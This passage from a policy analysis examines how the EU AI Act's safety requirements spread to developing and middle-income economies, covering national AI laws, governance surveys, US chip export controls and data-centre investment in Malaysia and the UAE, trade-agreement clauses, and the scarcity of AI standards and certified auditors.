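Vietnam adopted its AI law in 2025 (Viet Nam News, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, 2026). It was the first country in Southeast Asia to bring a comprehensive AI law into force, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). Like the EU's Act, the law regulates AI by risk and requires transparency and human supervision. The government listed 46 high-risk systems about four months after the law took effect, as Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam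 Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law* (2026) reported in July. A Vietnamese exporter benefits most from the similarity between the laws if its product is high-risk under both, because it could then use much of the same paperwork for both regulators. If only Vietnam lists the product, the exporter has to pay for compliance at home that its European customers don't ask for.

Peru legislated earlier, with a 2023 law that requires transparency, human oversight and data governance. The think tank ITIF describes the law as closely aligned with the EU's approach, though the EU had not yet finished its own law, so Peru could only follow a draft. The Center for European Policy Analysis counts two AI laws and 17 bills in Peru, but reports that analysts doubt the country has the oversight to make them work.

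Brazil's AI bill has moved slowly. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024), and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. In June 2026 the Chamber's president postponed the vote until he could reach an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November 2026, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its provisions on the press.

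Brazil's AI bill sorts systems by risk, as the EU's Act does, but it would also make AI developers pay rights holders. On copyright, the EU's Act requires only a policy and a summary of the training content, so a developer that already complies in Europe would have an extra cost in Brazil. Parts of the EU's approach may also become law through a separate consumer bill. A committee of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved that bill in June 2026, and it includes human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

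India and South Africa chose not to copy the EU's AI rules, and ITIF praises both for it. India's AI governance guidelines are voluntary, but it also has some binding rules. Online platforms must report certain offences to the authorities, and those that fail to act lose their legal protection from liability for what users post. India has no general AI law, but an Indian outsourcing company's European clients may ask for evidence that its systems are safe.

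South Korea's AI law uses the EU's language of risk and transparency but requires less before a product goes on sale. According to CEPA, developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry, and outside certification is optional. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. The EU's limit for breaches of its high-risk duties is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or, for larger firms, €15 million if that is higher. CEPA compares South Korea's cap with the EU's 7 percent maximum, which applies to banned practices.

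The gap between European and Korean fines therefore depends on the size of the company. A small firm with sales of €700,000 risks at most €21,000 in either place. A multinational with sales of €1 billion risks up to €30 million in Europe, about 1,400 times the Korean maximum. If a poorer country copied the Korean limit, its small firms would face much the same penalty as in Europe, while a multinational might treat the fine as a minor expense. The Korean authorities can also order a company to fix its product, and a multinational would find that harder to ignore.

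### Guidance that rarely binds

The most detailed survey of national rules, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), covers laws, guidelines, strategies and bills on general-purpose AI from 19 countries and the EU. None of these jurisdictions is home to a developer of the most advanced models. Six of the countries are developing economies: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and South Africa. The survey records rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning certain uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

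Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had rules in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the rules were in binding law. Kenya had rules in all four areas, none of them in binding law. South Africa had no rules in any area. Outside the EU, only South Korea had economy-wide duties in force requiring providers to assess risks.

Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have all drafted bills with mandatory duties for providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. Two Chilean experts told the survey team they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form. One said the text was closely modelled on the EU's Act and that universities, businesses and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it either.

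For exporters, the rules on testing matter most, because a company can show a test result to a buyer. Of the 136 provisions on testing and checking in the survey, 90 let companies assess themselves and 30 allowed an independent assessor, sometimes as an alternative to self-assessment. A local guideline that recommends self-assessment gives a foreign bank little reason to trust a supplier's results more. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills would go further by having a regulator accredit AI auditors, which could give local firms a certificate worth showing abroad, depending on the regulator's reputation.

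The survey also shows that other countries have adopted the EU law's category of high-risk uses, such as hiring, but only South Korea has adopted its separate category for powerful general-purpose models. Their laws therefore tend to place duties on the companies that use AI or build products with it. If a Kenyan bank ran a chatbot on an American model, for example, rules of this type would impose duties on the bank but not on the American developer. Poorer countries that import their AI and adopt such rules would place most of the compliance cost on their own firms.

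Schwab and colleagues built the survey's four areas partly from the EU's Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They did not choose the countries at random and did not include Vietnam. They also studied texts rather than practice, and the two can differ. For example, a Japanese expert told them that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but its chapter on evaluation counts a South Korean article as such a requirement.

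### Why investment before and after a law proves little

Vietnam's government and its critics will probably compare foreign investment before and after March 2026. That comparison would not isolate the effect of the safety rules, because the same law also contains help for business. *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)* (Viet Nam News, 2026) lists measures on AI infrastructure, skills and support for companies. The science ministry is also urging foreign companies to invest in research, training and infrastructure (*Việt Nam strengthens legal framework to promote AI cooperation and investment*, Viet Nam News, 2026). If investment rises, the subsidies may be the cause. The same problem arises in South Korea, which combined its law with tax breaks and research funds.

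Brazil may be slightly easier to study because its investment incentives are in a separate bill from its AI rules. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the AI bill, asked the Chamber to give priority to the other bill, which encourages investment in data centres, and ruled out merging the two (Sobreira, 2026, *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos*). If the incentives became law a year or two before the AI rules, economists could look for a change at each date. But companies plan data centres years ahead, and investors have known about the AI bill since 2023, so some may have already acted on what they expect it to say.

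Investment also varies a lot from year to year. Suppose that foreign investment in a country's technology sector typically differs from its long-run average by 30 percent in any one year, and that each year's difference is independent of the last. An economist who compares the average of n years before a law with the average of n years after it will typically be wrong by

30% × √(2 ÷ n)

With two years of investment data before and after a law, the typical error in estimating its effect is 30 percent, so a true gain of 10 percent would be undetectable. Reducing the error to 5 percent, half the size of the gain, would require 72 years of data both before and after the law. Data from dozens of countries would also reduce the error, but only if the countries passed similar laws and their investment did not rise and fall together.

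It would be better to compare companies within one country. Vietnam's list of high-risk systems separates the companies that make them from those that make other AI products. Both groups are affected by the same subsidies and recessions. If foreign funding fell for the first group relative to the second after the government published the list, the heavier duties on high-risk systems would be a likely cause. Researchers similarly compared data-heavy industries with others to study American venture funding after the GDPR. Vietnam may have too few AI companies for a precise result, and the comparison would miss any gain in reputation that all of them shared.

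### Companies that cite the EU's Act

The Thomson Reuters Foundation examined the AI disclosures of almost 3,000 companies around the world. Nearly half of those that cited the EU's AI Act were headquartered outside the EU, and American companies were the largest group among these, according to *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article by an outside contributor to The Brussels Times.

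Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) claims that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it. A company's location alone cannot show this, because the Act applies to many suppliers outside the EU. Some of these companies may cite the Act because it binds them.

Foreign companies could make up nearly half of those citing the Act even if few foreign companies cite it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,500 of the 3,000 companies were based outside the EU and 500 inside it, and that 400 companies cited the Act, 190 of them foreign. Only about 8 percent of foreign companies would then have cited it, compared with 42 percent of EU companies.

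A company that cites the Act has not necessarily changed its products. It might be warning shareholders about a legal risk, or complying only in Europe. The Brussels Times article argues that separate systems for different markets may prove too complex and risky, so the EU's rules will become companies' global standard. Yet it notes that some American firms responded to earlier EU laws by making separate versions of their products for Europe.

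Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether AI companies are more likely to apply one standard everywhere or treat markets differently. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can easily treat markets differently, because the expensive part, the model, can stay the same everywhere while only the documents and risk assessments change. A European customer would get the full documentation and a Ghanaian customer a short version. Iradukunda (2025) points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models contains safety measures that apply to the model itself, and that adapting a model to each market would be costly. Both could be right, in which case buyers in Ghana may get a model with European safety measures but none of the documents that would help them use it safely.

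The Foundation's data is of little use for studying developing economies because the published summaries do not separate them from rich ones. Large companies with formal disclosures are also very different from a 40-person data-labelling firm in Nairobi.

### How ready African suppliers are

Okoro and Radeljić studied the smaller and poorer markets of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt. They worked from laws, official guidance and published reports, and applied the same business situations to all four countries. In one, a company in Johannesburg, Lagos, Nairobi or Cairo scores loan applicants for a European bank. In another, an African bank buys an AI system from a European supplier.

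Research on four countries found that the main problem was usually scattered rules rather than missing ones. All four already regulate data protection, cybersecurity, outsourcing and banks. A Nairobi lender that keeps good records for Kenya's central bank has done some of the work a European client would ask for. But local rules do not determine whether the EU's AI Act covers the lender, whether its system is high-risk, or which company in the supply chain has to prove compliance.

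A company can also take on heavier duties without noticing. If the Nairobi lender puts its own brand on a scoring system it bought, or substantially modifies it, the lender may become the "provider" under the Act and take on the original developer's duties. To meet them, it would need the developer's technical files, which the developer may withhold to protect trade secrets or security. Much of the official guidance assumes that companies already have a list of the AI systems they use, but a small outsourcing firm, or a subsidiary whose parent company chooses its software, may not.

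Fraud detection, money-laundering checks and cybersecurity tools are not high-risk just because a bank uses them. A Nigerian company that sells fraud detection to a Spanish bank might therefore have much lighter duties than one that sells credit scores, although the bank could still demand similar evidence in its contract.

Okoro and Radeljić recommend seven steps, starting with mapping a company's links to the EU and listing its AI systems. They also ask European clients to keep their demands in proportion to the supplier's size. These suggestions are sensible, but the study did not measure how many African firms have lost or won European contracts because of the Act, or what compliance cost them. A survey of outsourcing companies could measure both fairly cheaply, and could begin before the high-risk duties apply in December 2027 to provide a baseline.

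### Products kept out of strict markets

Most developing economies buy far more AI than they sell, so a strict law could also hurt them if foreign developers chose not to offer their products there. ITIF says companies have begun to delay or withhold AI services in Europe because of complex and uncertain regulation.

ITIF's examples only partly support its argument. Apple warned that EU rules could delay its Apple Intelligence tools, but those rules were part of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. A country could copy the AI Act without adopting them. ITIF also mentions that Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and that Elon Musk's xAI rejected most of it. The code is voluntary, so a company can refuse to sign it and still sell its models in Europe.

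Withdrawal by foreign developers is a bigger danger for small markets, as the earlier example of a unique local rule showed, but the risk also depends on whom the law regulates. If a law applies only to local companies that use AI, foreign developers have little reason to leave, but the local companies may be unable to get the information they need to comply. If it also requires developers to supply documents, local users are better protected, but some developers may stay away.

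Economists could test how often developers withhold products by comparing when the same products launched in many countries, before and after each country's law took effect. They would have to allow for language, market size and payment systems, since AI products often reach poorer countries late even where no AI law exists. A delay might also leave a country better off, for example if a lending tool that wrongly rejected many applicants arrived a year later with the fault corrected.

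### The dispute over "regulatory imperialism"

In its January 2026 paper, ITIF's Center for Data Innovation calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism". It argues that the EU uses access to its market to make poorer countries adopt rules they had no part in writing, and that these rules hold back local companies and favour Western ones. The Center favours flexible, innovation-friendly regulation.

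Most of ITIF's evidence concerns data protection. Cape Verde's data regulator approved more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad in 2022 and fined nobody, which suggests the law produced more paperwork than protection. Kenya's regulator reported a 76 percent gap between the resources it needed and those it had. In Brazil, the number of Western companies selling privacy technology rose from zero to 17 in 2021, compared with four local ones. ITIF takes this to mean that the law mostly benefited foreign companies. But a count of companies does not show who made the sales, and a government seeking foreign investment might welcome the new companies.

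The paper's account of Kenya is weaker. According to the paper, investors put over $1 billion into technology start-ups between 2012 and 2018, and Kenya could no longer market itself as a competitive, data-driven economy after the data protection law of 2019. The paper gives no matching figure for the years after 2019, so readers cannot tell whether funding fell.

Part of the argument is also out of date. The paper, which ITIF published on 26 January 2026, named Brazil and Kenya among the countries that had copied the GDPR without winning an EU adequacy decision. Brazil won its decision the same week and Kenya has since concluded its talks, so copying the GDPR can lead to an adequacy decision.

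The charge of "imperialism" combines two claims. The first, that the EU binds foreign exporters who have no vote in Europe, is true, and a small supplier in Accra cannot negotiate the terms. But the same is true of any large market's rules on food or toys, and copying the EU's law in Ghana would not change it. The second claim, that the EU forces governments to copy its AI law, is harder to support. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa declined, and says that conforming to the EU is "no longer essential".

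Anda Bologa reached a similar conclusion in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank that promotes cooperation between Europe and the United States. She reported that apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. CEPA says the views are her own. She cites scholars who think that the Act is too complicated to copy and that the EU moved ahead of international talks on AI. Her count is now out of date, because Vietnam has a law in force and Kenya and Nigeria have bills. Canada may no longer belong on her list, since a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the country was unlikely to pass a general AI law.

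Defenders of the Act appeal to market access and to protection from harm. The Brussels Times article says that compliance lets a company sell AI products throughout the EU's single market, and that market forces alone will not make AI trustworthy, because the harms are often hidden and fall on people with little power to object. Market access gives a company in Lagos a reason to comply, but it does not give Nigeria a reason to require the same of companies that sell only to Nigerians. Protection does, because a faulty system that refuses a Nigerian a loan does harm whether or not the lender also sells in the EU.

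The two sides also disagree about costs, and there is little data on AI itself. ITIF's figure of nearly $3 million for a medium-sized company is for spending in 2017 and 2018 on the GDPR, a much broader law. CEPA says that under the AI Act start-ups "must pay auditors" before they launch. That is true of many medical devices that contain AI, but the Act lets makers of hiring and credit tools assess themselves. For a small African company selling such a tool, the main expense is likely to be staff time for testing, record-keeping and human review. Wages differ greatly between Nairobi and Munich, so a Kenyan minister would need to adjust even a good European estimate before using it.

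## Chips, finance and trade deals tied to AI rules

Governments and large suppliers sometimes bargain over AI rules directly instead of waiting for buyers and investors to react. The United States does this most, because American companies design most of the advanced chips that AI needs. It has made access to those chips depend on how partners guard them and has offered tariff terms to partners that promise to limit their digital regulation.

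*Security conditions* control who can access the hardware, for example by requiring a check on whether a data centre's customer belongs to a Chinese corporate group. *Safety rules* govern how AI systems behave, such as a requirement to test whether a credit-scoring tool treats applicants fairly. A country can meet every security condition without having any safety rules.

The evidence consists of agreements, official announcements and news reports about single cases. These show what one side demanded and what the other accepted, but not what would have happened without the deal. They also overrepresent deals that became public and miss cases where an investor quietly dropped a project over a country's AI rules.

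### G42 and Microsoft

G42 is an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, a rich country, so its case is little evidence of what a poor country could gain, but it shows in detail how such a bargain works. AP's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42* reports that the UAE's national security adviser oversees the company, and that G42 had promised to cut ties with Chinese hardware suppliers because American officials thought the company was too close to China.

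In April 2024 Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform to Microsoft's cloud. The companies also signed a binding Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which the US and UAE governments helped to shape but are not parties to. Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement holds both companies to American standards or better on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, customer checks, data protection and responsible AI. Most of these are security conditions. "Responsible AI" could cover how models behave, but Microsoft does not name a test that a model has to pass in either account.

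According to the same account, the Biden administration licensed Microsoft to ship the UAE chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and the Trump administration approved the equivalent of 60,400 more in September 2025. Microsoft attributes these approvals to its work on meeting the security conditions. It plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, including the stake in G42.

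In July 2026 the United States gave G42 direct access to advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule in the Federal Register, lets the UAE government and approved companies receive these chips without a licence. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, names G42 and its subsidiary Core42 among the approved companies. Both must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply to keep their status. G42 is also piloting a system that lets American partners see in real time how its chips are used, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

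The security commitments probably mattered, since American officials had objected to G42's Chinese links. But the UAE had more to offer. The rule cites the UAE's military cooperation against Iran, its export controls and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. Kenya could copy G42's security measures but could not match those offers. The rule's stated reasons do not include any Emirati law on how AI models behave.

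### Chip rules from 2025 to 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres elsewhere, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that such remote access fell outside its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS first tried to distinguish safe data centres from risky ones by letting data centres abroad apply for trusted status, which made it easier for them to receive chips (*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

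In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It would have sorted all countries into tiers for chip licences, and it added a control on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced closed models. The control on weights was still a security condition, because it concerned who could obtain a model rather than how the model behaved. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule, including the classification for model weights, in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

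The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the limits on shipping chips to renting them out. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around export restrictions. It also affects developing economies.

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion there, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
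- Anywhere in the world, exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in, or ultimately owned from, China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance*, the American measure of a chip's computing capacity. An A100 counts for about 5,000 units, so the threshold is roughly 2,400 A100s. If a Malaysian operator rents 1,500 A100s to a Chinese-owned company at each of two sites, neither site passes the threshold alone. But if the sites share workloads over a network, they count as one data centre with 15 million units, and the operator's supplier needs a licence.

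Operators therefore have to keep track of who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing power it uses across linked sites, because they can need a licence even after the chips are installed. Those that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. These checks do not cover whether customers have tested their AI tools, such as those used for hiring.

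American policy also favours American-owned companies. If a Malaysian company builds a data centre in Johor, its supplier needs a licence to send it chips that a qualifying American cloud company can receive without one. G42 has to become an American company to be sure of keeping its privileges. A developing country could accept every American condition and attract plenty of data centres while its own operators fall behind.

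### Malaysia and India

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports that data centres and cloud computing made up RM123.5 billion (about US$31 billion), or 35.2 percent, of the investment the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor across all sectors, followed by China and Singapore, so the country depends on both sides of the dispute.

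Five days after the rule took effect, the United States blacklisted a Singapore company, Megaspeed, and six related firms over the risk that they would divert chips to unauthorised users. It listed three of the seven under Malaysia. The Malaysian government told operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of them. The money-laundering grey list is only a partial parallel, because it names countries rather than companies.

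A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market" but has become more selective, and that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former data-centre project manager in Shanghai predicted that up to half of the capacity signed for in South-east Asia might never be built. Both spoke within days of the rule, so these are guesses. The manager also said that operators sign for more electricity than they may need to lock in prices, which suggests that some of that capacity would not have been built even without the rule. The investment figures count approved plans and stop in September, so they show how much was at risk but not how much Malaysia lost.

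Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted some of the American demands. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he will let the United States require American companies to send the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. He refused similar limits on Chinese or other foreign companies.

India is not one of the five countries that the November rule singles out. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an agreement under which G42 will deploy a supercomputer in India using technology from the American chipmaker Cerebras. G42, which had accepted American security conditions, became a supplier to a developing economy. India has no general AI law, while Brazil, which is on the list, has a detailed AI bill before its parliament. Two countries are too few to establish a pattern,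 but the contrast fits the United States' stated reason for the list, which is the risk of diversion, not domestic AI law.

### Conditions on finance

Microsoft attached conditions to its investment in G42, one of which was "responsible AI". In Malaysia, funders are concerned about whether a project can comply with American chip rules, since a data centre that cannot get chips cannot repay its loans. Neither example shows an investor asking whether the host country has an AI safety law.

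Development banks could set AI safety conditions. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, already requires its clients to meet environmental and social standards. If a development bank did the same for AI, a Kenyan lender that borrowed from it might have to test its credit-scoring software, while a competitor using its own capital would not. As with safety terms in a foreign client's contract, companies would accept these duties only if they expected to gain. The loan could also help pay for compliance.

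### Trade deals that limit digital rules

The United States asks its partners for more control over chips and less regulation of American technology companies. *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026), from the American technology industry group CCIA, lists reciprocal trade agreements that the Trump administration has concluded with Malaysia, Cambodia, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Jordan, Argentina, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala and Taiwan, as well as preliminary frameworks with the EU and India. CCIA reports a range of digital provisions across these deals and sees them as a possible template for future ones.

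Malaysia signed its reciprocal trade agreement with the United States in October 2025, and the White House (2025) published the text. The table shows what the agreement's main clauses could mean for a Malaysian AI law.

| Article | What Malaysia promised | Possible effect on an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | To admit American goods that meet American or international standards without further conformity assessment | Malaysia could not demand its own assessment of AI in American-made medical devices before admitting them |
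| 3.2 | Not to discriminate against American digital services | The United States could object to duties that fall mainly on American developers |
| 3.3 | To consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests | Could complicate a deal with the EU or China that includes AI rules |
| 3.4 | Not to require American companies to hand over source code or technology as a condition of doing business | Regulators could still demand code for a specific investigation |
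| 5.2 | To align with American export controls | Adds security conditions, not safety rules |

Article 3.1 also rules out digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. In an annex, Malaysia agreed to drop a contribution requirement for American social media and cloud providers (Digital Policy Alert, 2025). Another annex commitment requires the government to publish draft rules and consult the public on them (asialaw, 2025), which could improve an AI law.

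None of these clauses forbids an AI safety law, and Malaysia could probably require both local and American companies to test hiring tools. For physical products, however, Article 2.2 could put compliance costs on local companies but not their American competitors. If Malaysia required outside assessment of AI in medical devices, its own manufacturers would have to pay for it, while American ones could enter with their existing approvals. That would give local manufacturers a good reason to lobby against the law.

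The agreement ties these promises to the revised tariff that the United States applies to Malaysian goods. Under Article 5.3, the United States may end the deal and restore the tariff rate it set in April 2025 if Malaysia signs a new free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises essential American interests and talks do not resolve the matter. Malaysia's trade minister at the time, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, played down Article 3.3, saying that it requires consultation rather than American approval (Malay Mail, *‘Not mandatory, just consultation’*, 2025). But because Malaysia could lose its tariff terms, it has reason to treat an American objection as more than advice.

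The benefits Malaysia gets in return are less secure. Either country can leave the agreement with 180 days' notice, and the United States keeps the right to impose further tariffs to protect its economy or national security. Under Article 5.2, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when it administers export controls, but does not have to. Nearly 13 months after the signing, the United States put Malaysia on the list of countries that need chip licences. Büthe and Milner argue that treaties reassure investors by constraining governments, but this applies poorly to an agreement that leaves the United States so free to change its terms.

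Other trade agreements take a milder approach to AI. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) reports that only 2.5 percent of agreements worldwide have AI provisions, and cites the Cambodia-UAE agreement as a rare example involving one of the least developed countries. Khorana and Mahate find that a small group of countries writes the standard templates for AI and data clauses, while most others accept them. A poor country's AI rules may therefore depend partly on which template it signs first.

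### From security to safety

Accepting security conditions could make safety rules easier to adopt later. Data centres that track customers and log their use have records that a safety regulator could consult after an accident. Companies may also spread safety practices voluntarily. In February 2025, G42, Microsoft and an Abu Dhabi university founded the Responsible AI Future Foundation, which promotes responsible AI standards in the Middle East and the Global South.

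Chip rules and safety rules apply to different organisations and require different skills to enforce. Chip rules mostly concern a few data-centre operators, and American officials enforce them. Safety rules concern the many companies that build or use AI systems, and a domestic regulator has to enforce them. Tracing the owner of a shell company in Johor, for example, does not teach an official how to tell whether a hiring tool discriminates.

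A government that guards American chips well may get more of them, but adopting strict safety rules brings no extra chips and may draw American objections under the country's trade agreement. Malaysia promised to align with American export controls in a document that also limits how it may treat American digital services. If other countries accept similar terms, they could end up with close supervision of who uses their data centres but very little supervision of what the AI does there.

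## What the evidence implies for the spread of AI safety requirements

How far the older findings apply to AI depends on details such as who checks a system before a foreign client uses it and who can certify it. AI resembles food or clothing in some of these respects but differs sharply in others.

### Clients instead of customs officers

AI software does not pass through customs, so the EU's AI Act relies largely on people and companies inside Europe. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers European deployers, importers and distributors, as well as the representatives that foreign providers appoint. These parties can face penalties themselves, so they have reason to check foreign suppliers.

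A software company may lose less when a client refuses its product than a peanut exporter loses when a port refuses a shipment. The exporter can lose the whole cargo, while the software company can correct a fault or add a missing document and try again. But each client can write its own questionnaire, whereas a port applies the same limit to every exporter. The Pakistani textile manufacturer that pays for 15 overlapping standards is therefore a better precedent for software companies than the food refusals, which are more relevant to AI inside physical products that cross a border, such as medical scanners.

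### A European standard and an international one

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should govern its AI systems. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a separate standard.

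CEN-CENELEC published EN 18286, a quality management standard for the EU AI Act, in July 2026, and it applies to AI providers in any sector, according to *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026). It gained legal force on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows EN 18286 now has the legal presumption of compliance, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not give.

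The Commission requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to have a small drafting group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The first standard took about three months to gain legal force after publication. If the others take as long, those published in December 2026 will gain it in the spring of 2027.

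For now, a country that aligns its rules with the AI Act is mostly aligning with a regional standard. In older trade agreements, this kind of alignment was associated with lower exports. The comparison is imperfect because a company can follow both the European and international AI standards with one version of its product, although it needs more records and audits. The two sets of standards may also become more similar, since the Commission says that European standards bodies prefer international standards where these fit the law and can adopt them in full.

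The number of standards is also a burden. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that firms do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance.

Suppliers in poorer countries have little say in the European standards. Experts join the drafting committee through their national standards bodies, and an EU programme has given more than €7 million to over 900 European experts for work on digital standards. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). ISO is more open in principle and pays for some delegates from developing countries, but low-income countries still sit on few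 of its committees.

Negotiations between governments are similarly lopsided. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) counts 118 countries that belong to none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the United Nations. Schwab and colleagues note that eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its AI treaty, but none was African.

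### Few certificates and few auditors

Auditors matter mainly for voluntary certificates and for AI in regulated products. Very few organisations hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard. NovelVista, a training company, cites an estimate of about 350 worldwide by mid-2026 and notes that no official count exists. ISO's survey for 2024 does not cover the standard, but it counted 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, according to GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). On these rough figures, there are about 4,200 ISO 9001 certificates for every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

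India has gone further than most developing economies. Its accreditation board accredits auditors for ISO/IEC 42001, according to NABCB's *News Updates May 2026* (2026). India has also adopted it as a national standard, but only two major organisations there had publicly announced certificates by early 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. SGS's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence Management* (2025) describes a certificate that a Swiss-based auditor issued for two offices of a global accounting firm. That is weak evidence of whether a 40-person outsourcing company could get one.

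Accredited auditors are scarce in richer countries too. In September 2026, only four certification bodies had accreditation for the AI standard from the joint accreditor for Australia and New Zealand (Lagonsin, 2026, *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*).

A foreign buyer may also find a certificate hard to check. The consultancy Tesseract Academy notes in *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) that the requirements for ISO 42001 auditors came out 19 months after the standard itself. Auditors accredited in the meantime had to meet only older, more general requirements. Britain's public register of accredited auditors did not mention the standard nine months after the first accreditation for it. A company can also exclude some of the standard's 38 controls, and the certificate does not show which. Tesseract Academy advises buyers to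 ask for the certificate number, the date of the auditor's accreditation and the list of exclusions.

All this makes the certificate a weaker signal for an unknown company in Accra, the kind of company that needs it most. But a company that gets certified now will stand out, and early adopters of ISO 9000 gained more than late ones.

Some governments have set up institutes to test AI. When these institutes formed an international network in 2024, Kenya was the only developing economy among the founding members. India announced its own institute in 2025. But these institutes concentrate on the most capable models and do not certify products such as a local company's hiring tool. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked the power to act on its findings.

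### Who can fix the fault

A Ugandan farmer can lower the risk of aflatoxin by drying maize properly. A Lagos start-up that builds a hiring tool on an American company's closed model has much less control. It can test and filter the results and have people review them, but it cannot retrain the model to remove a bias. Pressure from clients may therefore improve an AI product less than it improved the Egyptian rugs, because the rug makers controlled how they wove.

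The start-up also depends on the developer for technical information, which the AI Act requires developers to share. If Nigeria copied only the Act's duties for high-risk uses, its start-ups would have to document systems whose most important part they could not examine. The Tony Blair Institute argues that countries that make AI and countries that mainly use it have different interests in regulating it, and this is a clear example.

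### Whether buyers pay for safety

Nobody has yet measured whether buyers pay more for AI that meets a safety standard. The evidence from older certificates and rules is mixed. Foreign customers paid more for Egyptian rugs whose quality they could see, but Ugandan traders paid nothing extra for clean maize, and prices did not rise significantly when countries tightened pesticide limits.

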